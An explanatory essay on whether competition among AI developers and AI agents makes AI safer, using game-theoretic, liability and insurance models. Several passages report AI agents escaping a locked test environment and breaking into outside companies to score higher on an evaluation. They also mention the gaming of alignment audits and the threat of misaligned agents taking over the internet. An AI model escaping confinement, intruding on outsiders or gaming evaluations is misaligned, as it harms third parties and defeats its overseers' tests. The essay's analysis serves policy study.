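# Competition among AI firms and AI agents: does it discipline them or make outcomes worse?

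## What is in dispute

People who study or build AI disagree about whether competition between AI companies makes the technology safer or more dangerous. These companies compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and investors' money. Competition for customers usually pushes prices down towards cost and quality up, because a buyer who gets a bad deal from one seller can go to another.

The disagreement became a matter of public policy in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But an agreement among rivals to slow down together resembles a cartel, which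 antitrust law exists to prevent. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the companies' call for an exemption from that law as a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", or building barriers that keep new rivals out (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law leaves enough room for rivals to cooperate on safety.

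### Firms and agents

Competition in AI can mean two different contests. One is between the firms that build or sell it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are frontier developers, which train the most capable general models. Their managers watch rivals' release dates as they decide how long to test a model before release, how much to spend on securing it and whether to hold it back. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?* that this contest will be a constant race with no finish line. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that firms in a perpetual race still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

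The other contest is between AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on their own. A retailer can let an agent set its prices, and a customer can let another agent look for the cheapest offer. Each agent chooses how to pursue the goal its owner sets, often faster than a person could follow. Automated share trading is an older example of the effects such speed can have. Askell and colleagues mention flash crashes, which are sudden falls in price that trading algorithms set off.

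Evidence about competition among AI firms does not automatically apply to competition among AI agents, or vice versa. A company concerned about its reputation over ten years is in a different position from a pricing program that runs for an afternoon, even where the same mathematics describes both.

### A game with two firms

Market discipline is the pressure that lost customers, lost reputation, liability and insurance costs put on a firm to behave well. In the textbook case, firms and buyers both know how safe the products are, and buyers prefer safer ones, so they refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. A small game shows how much depends on that reaction.

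Two invented developers, North and South, are about to release similar models. Each can finish its safety tests or cut them short. Cutting them short saves money and gets the model to customers sooner. The table gives each firm's profit in made-up units, with North's first.

| | South tests fully | South cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| North tests fully | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| North cuts its tests | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

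If South tests fully, North earns 6 by doing the same and 8 by cutting its testing, because it then reaches customers while South is still testing. If South cuts its testing, North earns 1 by testing fully and 3 by cutting. North earns 2 more by cutting, whatever South does, and South faces the same payoffs. So both cut and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested fully.

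This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If North alone went back to full testing, its payoff would fall from 3 to 1. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. If North believes that South will test fully with probability *p*, North earns on average 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 1, by testing, and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 3, by cutting. Cutting earns 2 more at every value of *p*, so trusting South gives North no reason to test fully.

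The result changes if buyers find out when a firm has cut its tests and many of them leave, so that a firm that cuts alone earns 4 instead of 8, with the other payoffs unchanged. If South tests, North now earns 6 by testing and only 4 by cutting, so full testing by both firms is a Nash equilibrium. Cutting by both firms is still an equilibrium too, because a firm that expects its rival to cut prefers 3 to 1. North's choice now depends on how much it trusts South. If *p* is the probability North assigns to South testing, North expects to earn 5*p* + 1 by testing and *p* + 3 by cutting, so it tests if it thinks South is more likely than not to do the same.

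The reversal is complete if buyers who leave the careless firm switch to the careful one. If a firm that tests alone then earns 5 rather than 1, North does better by testing whether South tests (6 against 4) or cuts (5 against 3), and the only remaining equilibrium is for both to test. Economists use models of reputation to work out when buyers react this strongly, and models of technology races to work out when the reward for speed outweighs buyers' reaction.

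Askell and colleagues, who make the same comparison using letters instead of numbers, acknowledge how much it simplifies. Firms can take more or less care, and a firm can be careless without choosing to be, because it failed to foresee what too little testing would lead to. Real rivals also interact repeatedly, so they can reward care and retaliate against carelessness. A game that the firms play only once therefore probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

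### Four kinds of harm

Whether the 8 in the table falls to 4 depends on who gets hurt and on what the buyer can find out.

Market discipline is strongest when a harm falls on the buyer and the buyer can see it before buying. For example, a careless firm loses a sale when a company tries out its coding model, sees it delete files and goes to another supplier. The economist Phillip Nelson used the term "search quality" for a quality that buyers can determine by inspection before they buy, and gave the style of a dress as an example.

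Harm can also fall on the buyer and stay hidden at the time of purchase. With an "experience good", the buyer can discover the harm through use. Dulleck and colleagues give wine as the example in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. With a credence good, the buyer cannot tell even after use. A patient who has lost an appendix, for instance, cannot tell whether it had to come out. Much of what matters about an AI model is similarly hard to judge after use. A firm that screens job applicants with a model may never learn which good candidates it turned away. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer of a complex model to an airline passenger, who cannot evaluate the aviation software. They add that waiting for failures to show up is a poor method if a failure could be irreversible.

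More competition does not correct buyers' ignorance about quality. *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of an insect repellent that buyers believe works but is too weak to affect insects. Competition drives the price down to cost, so sellers make no profit from the deception, but the repellent gets no better and buyers still waste their money.

A different problem arises when harm falls on people who are not party to the action that causes it, which economists call a negative externality. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which, as Askell and colleagues observe, endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims are not the customers and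 the customers have no complaint. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Liability law can make a firm pay for losses it causes outsiders, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law does so reliably for AI, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because developers, application builders and users share responsibility. The remedy also depends on how many people are harmed. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, starts with a noisy bakery, whose few neighbours can bargain with it over compensation or free bread. Air pollution across a city affects too many people for bargaining, so a government has to step in. Global pollution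 requires governments to agree with each other, which they do far less well.

The most extreme case is a catastrophe that also ruins the rival firms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic itself would be unlikely to escape the damage, so a firm has a selfish reason to prevent such an event that it lacks when only strangers suffer.

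That reason may still be too weak. Say that, in the original table, each firm that cuts its tests adds a 10% chance of a disaster that costs North and South 15 each. A firm that cuts alone then expects 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, which is still more than the 6 it expects if both test. If both cut, each expects 3 − 3 = 0, which is still more than the −0.5 that a careful firm expects beside a careless one. So both cut and expect to earn nothing. Cutting gains a firm 2 but adds an expected loss of a tenth of the damage it would suffer in a disaster, so testing is the better choice whatever the rival does only if that damage exceeds 20. A company also can't lose more than it owns, and Askell and colleagues note that this cap could lead firms to give the largest risks too little weight.

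### Three yardsticks

People can agree about what competition does to firms' behaviour and still disagree about whether the result is good, because they measure it differently.

One measure is the buyers' gain, or consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. The worth has to be the true worth, because buyers can think they have gained when they haven't, as the people who bought the useless repellent did.

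Another benchmark, joint profit, is what rivals would choose if they maximised their combined profit. By this measure, North and South do badly when they both cut their tests, because their combined profit falls from 12 to 6. The benchmark does not count the effects on buyers and bystanders.

The broadest measure is the welfare of everyone affected, which adds up the gains and losses of firms, buyers and outsiders. Textbook "total surplus" often counts only buyers and sellers, which is fine if nobody else is harmed. For AI, the measure may have to cover many outsiders. Askell and colleagues include future generations, who cannot penalise a company today.

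The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on competition. Suppose, again with invented figures, that North and South cut their prices instead of their safety tests, with the same effect on their profits. Buyers gain the 6 that the firms lose, plus 2 from purchases that the old price had put off. If the firms cut tests, buyers gain 4 from getting the models earlier, after allowing for their faults, and outsiders lose 5.

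| Both firms cut | Joint profit | Buyers | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| their prices | −6 | +8 | 0 | +2 |
| their safety tests | −6 | +4 | −5 | −7 |

Two firms that undercut each other on price, or cut back on safety to compete, would both be better off if they could agree to stop. The public should want them to reach that agreement on safety but not on prices. Askell and colleagues make this point by comparing a price war with pollution. Both leave the companies worse off, but only the price war is mostly good for consumers. The same applies to AI agents that set prices. If two of them learn to stop undercutting each other, they raise their owners' joint profit at the buyers' expense.

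A company's wish for an agreement with its rivals is weak evidence about whether the public would gain from one, since joint profit would rise by 6 in either row. This holds even if the company sincerely believes in the danger. Max von Thun, who directs the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the industry are sincere in their views on AI safety. He also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which gives them a second reason to favour strict rules.

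### Four positions

The debate has four main positions, and one person can hold more than one of them. Amodei, for instance, warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut safety to keep up until all are less safe than they would prefer. In the same essay, he hopes for a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety.

- Competition makes AI firms careful, because a firm that harms people loses customers to its rivals and faces lawsuits, higher insurance costs and a damaged name.
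- A race makes AI firms careless, because any firm that slows down alone to work on safety loses ground to those that do not.
- The danger is too little competition, because a few companies that control the leading models can use safety as a pretext for shutting out rivals, and, as an open letter that Willison quotes on his weblog argues, leave everyone dependent on a small number of points of failure.
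- Competing AI systems will displace human control, because people and organisations that keep decisions in human hands will lose out to those that hand them over to faster and cheaper machines.

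## The case that competition makes firms careful

People who hold this position argue that a firm usually stands to lose more in sales than it saves by being careless, so even companies that don't mean well have a reason to be careful.

### What keeps a seller honest

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. They assumed that managers care only about money, and that buyers tell each other as soon as a firm has cheated and never trust it again.

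In a simple version of their model, a seller can make a good product at a unit cost of *cH* or a poor one at *cL*, and buyers can't tell which they have until they have used it. Both sell at the price *p*. A seller that cheats saves *cH* − *cL* on each unit, but only once. After that it loses the margin *p* − *cH* that it would have earned in every later period. At an interest rate of *r* per period, that lost stream is worth (*p* − *cH*)/*r* today. If the quantity sold stays the same, honesty pays when

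(*p* − *cH*)/*r* ≥ *cH* − *cL*.

Suppose the good product costs 10 to make, the poor one costs 6 and the interest rate is 10%. Cheating by selling the poor product as the good one saves 4. A margin of 0.4 per period is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4 today, so the seller stays honest at any price of 10.4 or more. At a price of 10.2, the future margin is worth only 2, and the seller does better to cheat. Klein and Leffler also let a cheating firm expand its output, which raises the margin needed, but they show that under most cost conditions some price is still high enough to keep the firm honest.

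More competition can therefore make outcomes worse. Textbook competition pushes the price down to cost, which is 10. An honest firm then earns no margin, so it has nothing to lose by cheating and 4 to gain. Buyers who understand this won't believe any promise of quality and will pay no more than 6. The good product disappears, even if buyers would have paid 10.4 for it.

Klein and Leffler answer that competition need not push the price that far. Buyers who know the costs treat any price below 10.4 as a sign of poor quality, so a new firm can't win them over by undercutting. It competes instead by spending money on things that would be worthless if its customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. Firms keep entering until each has sunk 4 for every unit it sells per period. The margin of 0.4 is then an ordinary 10% return on that spending, so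 the firm makes no excess profit, but it would still lose the 4 per unit if its customers left.

Production equipment that a firm can't resell also gives it a reason to keep its customers' trust. By this reasoning, so does the money that a frontier developer has sunk into training a model, as long as its prices are high enough to earn the money back. A price war that cut prices to the cost of running the model would remove that reason.

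The necessary margin also depends on how patient the firm is and how quickly buyers notice. Raising the interest rate from 10% to 50% raises the margin from 0.4 to 2. If the rate stays at 10% but buyers take five periods to discover the cheating instead of one, it has to be 4 × (1.1⁵ − 1), or about 2.4. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no margin is enough. The firm has no later sales to lose in its last period, so buyers won't trust it then. That leaves it with nothing to lose in the period before, and so on back to the start. A developer that expects to run out of money next year is in a similar position.

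### What lawsuits add

A firm can be liable even when its customers haven't noticed anything wrong. Economists and lawyers disagree about how much more careful this makes firms than the fear of losing sales alone.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that product liability adds little for widely sold products, because newspapers and regulators watch these products closely and a large firm has a lot of sales to lose. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, although a government study later blamed the drivers. In the 1970s and 1980s, the amount that makers of small aircraft spent on liability and legal defence grew about ninefold, but researchers found no drop in fatal accidents that they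 could trace to the increase. For each dollar that reaches a victim in a liability lawsuit, the two sides together also spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that Polinsky and Shavell demand strong statistical evidence for lawsuits but accept a handful of anecdotes about markets. They also point out that markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Lawsuits can speed up the reaction by revealing facts that make the news and alert regulators, so customer pressure might be weaker without them. Small aircraft are also an unusual test case, because much of the technology that keeps them safe is needed to keep them in the air. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large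 firms. It found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though executives often couldn't tell from the lawsuits what they should change.

Courts also find it harder to judge new products than familiar ones, and the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that a bias against novel risks could hold back products that would have made people safer overall.

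The studies are too few and too crude to settle how much liability helps customers. But much of the concern about AI is for people who aren't customers, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger for such people. Their example is fishermen harmed by an oil spill, who can't take their business elsewhere because they don't buy from the oil company. A company hacked by somebody else's AI agent is in the same position. Polinsky and Shavell also expect customers to react weakly when a harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace to the product, as many of the feared harms from AI would be.

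### The firm that cannot pay

Liability deters a firm less when the damage it could cause is greater than everything it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents an expected $1 billion of damage a year. But the owners can't lose more than $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $200 million a year to them. If it costs $500 million a year, they won't pay for it, even if they are certain that a court would hold the company liable for all the damage.

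Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. Spending $500 million on the precaution would then save the developer $1 billion in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

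In late 2026, nobody sold enough insurance to cover the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies, which specialist insurers put at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The reinsurer Munich Re offered a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, or 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it didn't exist.

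Insurers were also withdrawing cover for AI risks from the ordinary policies that other businesses buy. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 US states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that standard wordings from the Insurance Services Office exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI. A filed exclusion doesn't end up in every policy. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

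The attack on Hugging Face in July showed how uncertain insurance cover can be for the company whose agents do the damage. The law firm Stewarts thinks, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), that a typical cyber policy may well pay a victim of such an attack, because it covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever gained it. But the developer's own cyber policy won't automatically pay for harm to others. The developer's cover for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which may be hard to establish when an agent acted unexpectedly.

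Insurance has mixed effects on care. A business that can't insure against its chatbot's mistakes has to pay for them itself, so it has more reason to choose a reliable model. Specialist policies also help, because insurers often run simulated tests before they agree to cover a system, which amounts to an outside audit. But some of these policies exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which could include most large models.

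Some industry officials want the US government to guarantee AI companies' liabilities. That would help victims get paid, but it would also weaken the incentive to be careful that liability is supposed to create, unless the government charged careless developers more than careful ones.

### A race towards safer models?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models quickly has given developers powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Critics of competition fear that the same pressure will start a race to the bottom.

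Rinehart's main example is Petri, an auditing agent that holds realistic, multi-turn conversations with another model to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A separate model then scores the conversations. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Petri gave the company its first alignment measure to "hill-climb on", meaning that researchers can try a change, see whether the score improves and keep what works. Rinehart reports that Petri's misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made significant progress.

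This argument draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. In his view, each correction makes the next one easier, and a society that stops because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the chance to learn how to manage the danger.

Rinehart's evidence shows that models improved during a period of intense competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. Anthropic's researchers might have built such tools without any rivals, and Rinehart calls xAI, which faced the same rivals, "a different story altogether". Training against an audit's score may also produce models that are better at passing the audit than at behaving well elsewhere. Rinehart warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. Three months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging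 Face. Learning from mistakes also works only if people survive them and can correct them.

A second argument, about the businesses that use AI, comes from an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, summarised in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a company has good commercial reasons not to deploy a system it can't control, because it has to deal with the consequences when the system goes wrong. They expect this incentive to work best where people can tell who caused a harm and the law makes that party pay, as with aircraft and self-driving cars but not social media. They would treat AI safety much like cybersecurity, as a continuous job of finding and fixing particular weaknesses, and don't expect a final solution.

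Aviation supports the argument only in part, because market pressure there is backed by regulation and public investigation. As Polinsky and Shavell describe, US regulators set strict standards for how companies build and maintain aircraft, and a public agency investigates every civil accident, which is a large part of why everyone can find out who was at fault. The argument also assumes that the danger arises when a customer uses a system. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so no customer had the chance to reject them.

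### Tsoy's model of a supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to work out how much safety such businesses would pay for. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider bears none of this directly.

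The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take it all.

Everyone looks ahead, so solving the game means working backwards from the last step. An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how expensive the remaining errors are and β is how quickly more data reduces them. The first few examples lower the cost much more than later ones do.

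At step 4, an agency with lower costs sells more and its rivals sell less. An agency considering extra safety training at step 3 therefore expects both to spend less on accidents and to take customers from its rivals. If all the agencies had one owner, the gain from taking customers would mostly disappear, because those customers would come from the owner's other agencies. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

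Tsoy's formulas give the size of this effect. When one of *m* agencies cuts its costs slightly, its own profit rises by (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much as joint profit, where γ measures how similar the agencies' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If the products are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the effect disappears.

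The table applies the formulas with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 to a case where the provider does little and the agencies add their own training. It shows the amount of safety data behind each agency's chatbot, scaled so that the joint-profit level for two agencies is 100. Market welfare is joint profit plus the buyers' gain.

| | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Level that maximises joint profit | 100 | 63 |
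| Level that competing agencies choose | 115 | 95 |
| Level that maximises market welfare | 132 | 99 |

In both columns, competition produces more safety than the level that maximizes joint profit, but less than the level that is best for buyers and firms together. With these values of β and γ, it takes at least eight agencies for competition to exceed that last level. Going from two agencies to five lowers the amount that each one chooses from 115 to 95, because each agency sells less when it has more rivals, so a saving on every sale is worth less to it.

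The provider's safety training improves every agency's chatbot at once, so the more agencies there are, the more the training is worth. If there are enough agencies, the provider may do so much training that they add none of their own, and total safety then rises with the number of agencies. But the provider is paid only through access fees, which it negotiates after paying for the training, and the bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half of the benefit through a flat subscription, and a parameter for how well its general training carries over to the agencies' tasks is also 0.5. Then, as long as the agencies still add training of their own, the provider stops at a quarter of the level that would maximise joint profit. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid it to do more training, but each negotiates separately.

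In the model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment and can raise it, but a minimum that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become rarer in a predictable way as training data increases. He explicitly excludes catastrophes and assumes that no agency gains enough from AI to drive the others out of business. His main model has only one provider, so the competition is between the companies that use AI. The model does not directly show whether rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either of them more careful.

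### The least careful developer

Even if competition makes most developers safer, it may not make all of them safe. That is a minor problem when each firm's mistakes hurt only its own customers, who can leave, but a serious one when a single firm's mistake could hurt everyone.

If five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. If competition leads four of them to cut their risk to 0.1% while the fifth changes nothing, the total falls to about 1.4%. The fifth developer then accounts for most of the remaining risk, and the total can't fall below 1% however careful the other four become.

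Supporters of competition can reply that the fifth developer will lose its customers. This is plausible if its models also fail those customers, since a model that ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a risk to others. It is less plausible if only outsiders are at risk. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* explains why with the example of the noisy bakery. Each customer knows that buying one loaf makes almost no difference to the noise, so even people who want a quieter town buy the cheaper bread.

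Supporters' view is also compatible with a legal minimum for the firms that customers fail to discipline. Polinsky and Shavell, who trust markets more than most legal scholars do, rely on both safety regulation and lost sales when they argue that widely sold products need fewer lawsuits.

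## The case that a race makes firms careless

A firm can value its reputation and still cut corners if being first is worth more to it than the customers it might lose. Many people who build AI think their own companies are in this position. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 and added a comment that going slower would give people time they badly need, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

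The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. OpenAI replied that the world may need to slow AI development "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

Amodei, who also signed, went further in September and wrote that AI companies must slow down now. Two things had convinced him. Since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up the development of its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also made him fear what more capable agents could do. He proposed three steps:

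1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides keep it.

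Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which doesn't limit how fast it can go. The plan limits speed only where rivals would accept the same limits. A worried company under competitive pressure would behave this way, but so would one that wanted credit for caution without giving up much. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already made a similar appeal in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe from the companies' "rush to build".

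Such statements are evidence of what people in the industry believe. Researchers have built several mathematical models to explain how firms that all fear a disaster could still make it more likely.

### How a small lead becomes a small amount of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its speed after precautions, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster then follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

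A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity in the model, measures how much a team dislikes losing. A rival's safe win is as good for the team as its own when *e* = 0, and as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the version in which every team knows the others' capabilities. Say that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and then expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when

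*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could take the lead by dropping to just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. The leader would cut its own safety to get back in front, and the cuts would continue until the leader reached 0.4. Both teams would do better if both chose full safety. The leader would still win and would receive 1 instead of an expected 0.4, and its rival would receive 0.5 instead of an expected 0.2.

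Adding teams shrinks the leader's margin. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1). The table shows the average chance of disaster from Bova and colleagues' formula, again with *e* = 0.5.

| Number of teams | Capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% |
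| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |

In the first column, the teams are so alike that whoever takes more risk usually wins. In the second, skill often decides the race, and a strong leader can be careful and still win.

Teams can also become less safe when they know more about each other, a result the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. Take two teams with capabilities between 0 and 0.5 that know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If both start at safety *s*, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by 2δ. Winning is worth 0.5*s* more to it than losing, so it gains δ*s*. But the cut also lowers its payoff by δ in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an average loss of δ/2. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% when the teams know everything. A tiny cut then decides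 the race between level teams, so a team that knows its rival is level with it gives up nearly all its safety.

This is a warning about publishing how close the competitors are, not an argument against evaluators who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. However, someone working inside a company will learn both kinds of information.

### Why firms join a race they would rather avoid

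Firms also have limited money, chips and staff, so putting more into speed leaves less for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off in a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

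A calculation much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all firms' effort on speed. With one equal rival, a firm that raises its effort by 10% lifts its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With nine equal rivals, the same increase lifts its chance from 10% to 10.9%, or about 9%. A firm's expected gain from the race is proportional to its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its AGI is safe. So, for the same 10% increase in effort, a firm with nine rivals will accept almost twice as large a proportional fall in the chance that its AGI is safe as a firm with one rival.

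Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when enough firms compete, they keep racing even though AGI's expected value to them is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they race because "other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize worth 40, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. If one firm develops AGI alone, the chance of disaster is 30%. If both race, the chance is 40%, and each firm wins half the time.

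| | The other firm stays out | The other firm races |
|---|---|---|
| This firm stays out | 0 | −30 |
| This firm races | −2 | −28 |

A firm that expects the other to race does better by racing too, since −28 is better than −30. Yet both would be far better off if neither raced. With these figures, a firm that trusts the other to stay out will also stay out. If the prize were 50 instead of 40, racing alone would be worth 5, so that trust would no longer be enough to keep a firm from racing.

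The researchers offer this as one reason the heads of AI companies warn about the technology, invest billions in it and ask for regulation, which would relieve the pressure on each firm by binding them all.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the model, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few enough firms that AGI is still worth having on average, more resources can make disaster less likely, because firms use part of them to protect a prize they value. With more firms than that, extra resources make disaster more likely. Limiting access to chips could therefore increase the risk of disaster when there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a public AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could encourage private firms to be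 more careful.

### When a bigger disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that firms may not stop even when the possible disaster is severe. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which rational rivals deploy a technology even though they expect to lose by doing so.

In a simplified version, two rivals can each deploy a technology that causes a disaster with probability *q*, whoever deploys it. The disaster costs each rival *D*, and deploying first without a disaster earns the prize *P*. A firm that goes first expects (1 − *q*)*P* − *qD*. If it waits and its rival goes first, it expects −*qD*. Going first is better by (1 − *q*)*P*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so a larger *D* makes the race worse for everyone without giving either firm a reason to wait.

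The cancellation depends on the firm having no influence over the risk. North and South, the invented developers in the earlier testing game, had a reason to test once a disaster would harm them enough, because each could make itself safer by its own choice. Tan's firms can't lower the risk, because the rival will deploy anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can settle on safe development if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. Those players choose before the race begins, while Tan's firms are already in it.

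Liability that only the deploying firm pays does not cancel out. In Tan's full model, it closes the suicide region once it reaches 2*D*, the combined damage to both rivals. Such liability deters a firm only if the firm could pay that much. Sharing the prize with the loser also works, because a firm then gains less by going first.

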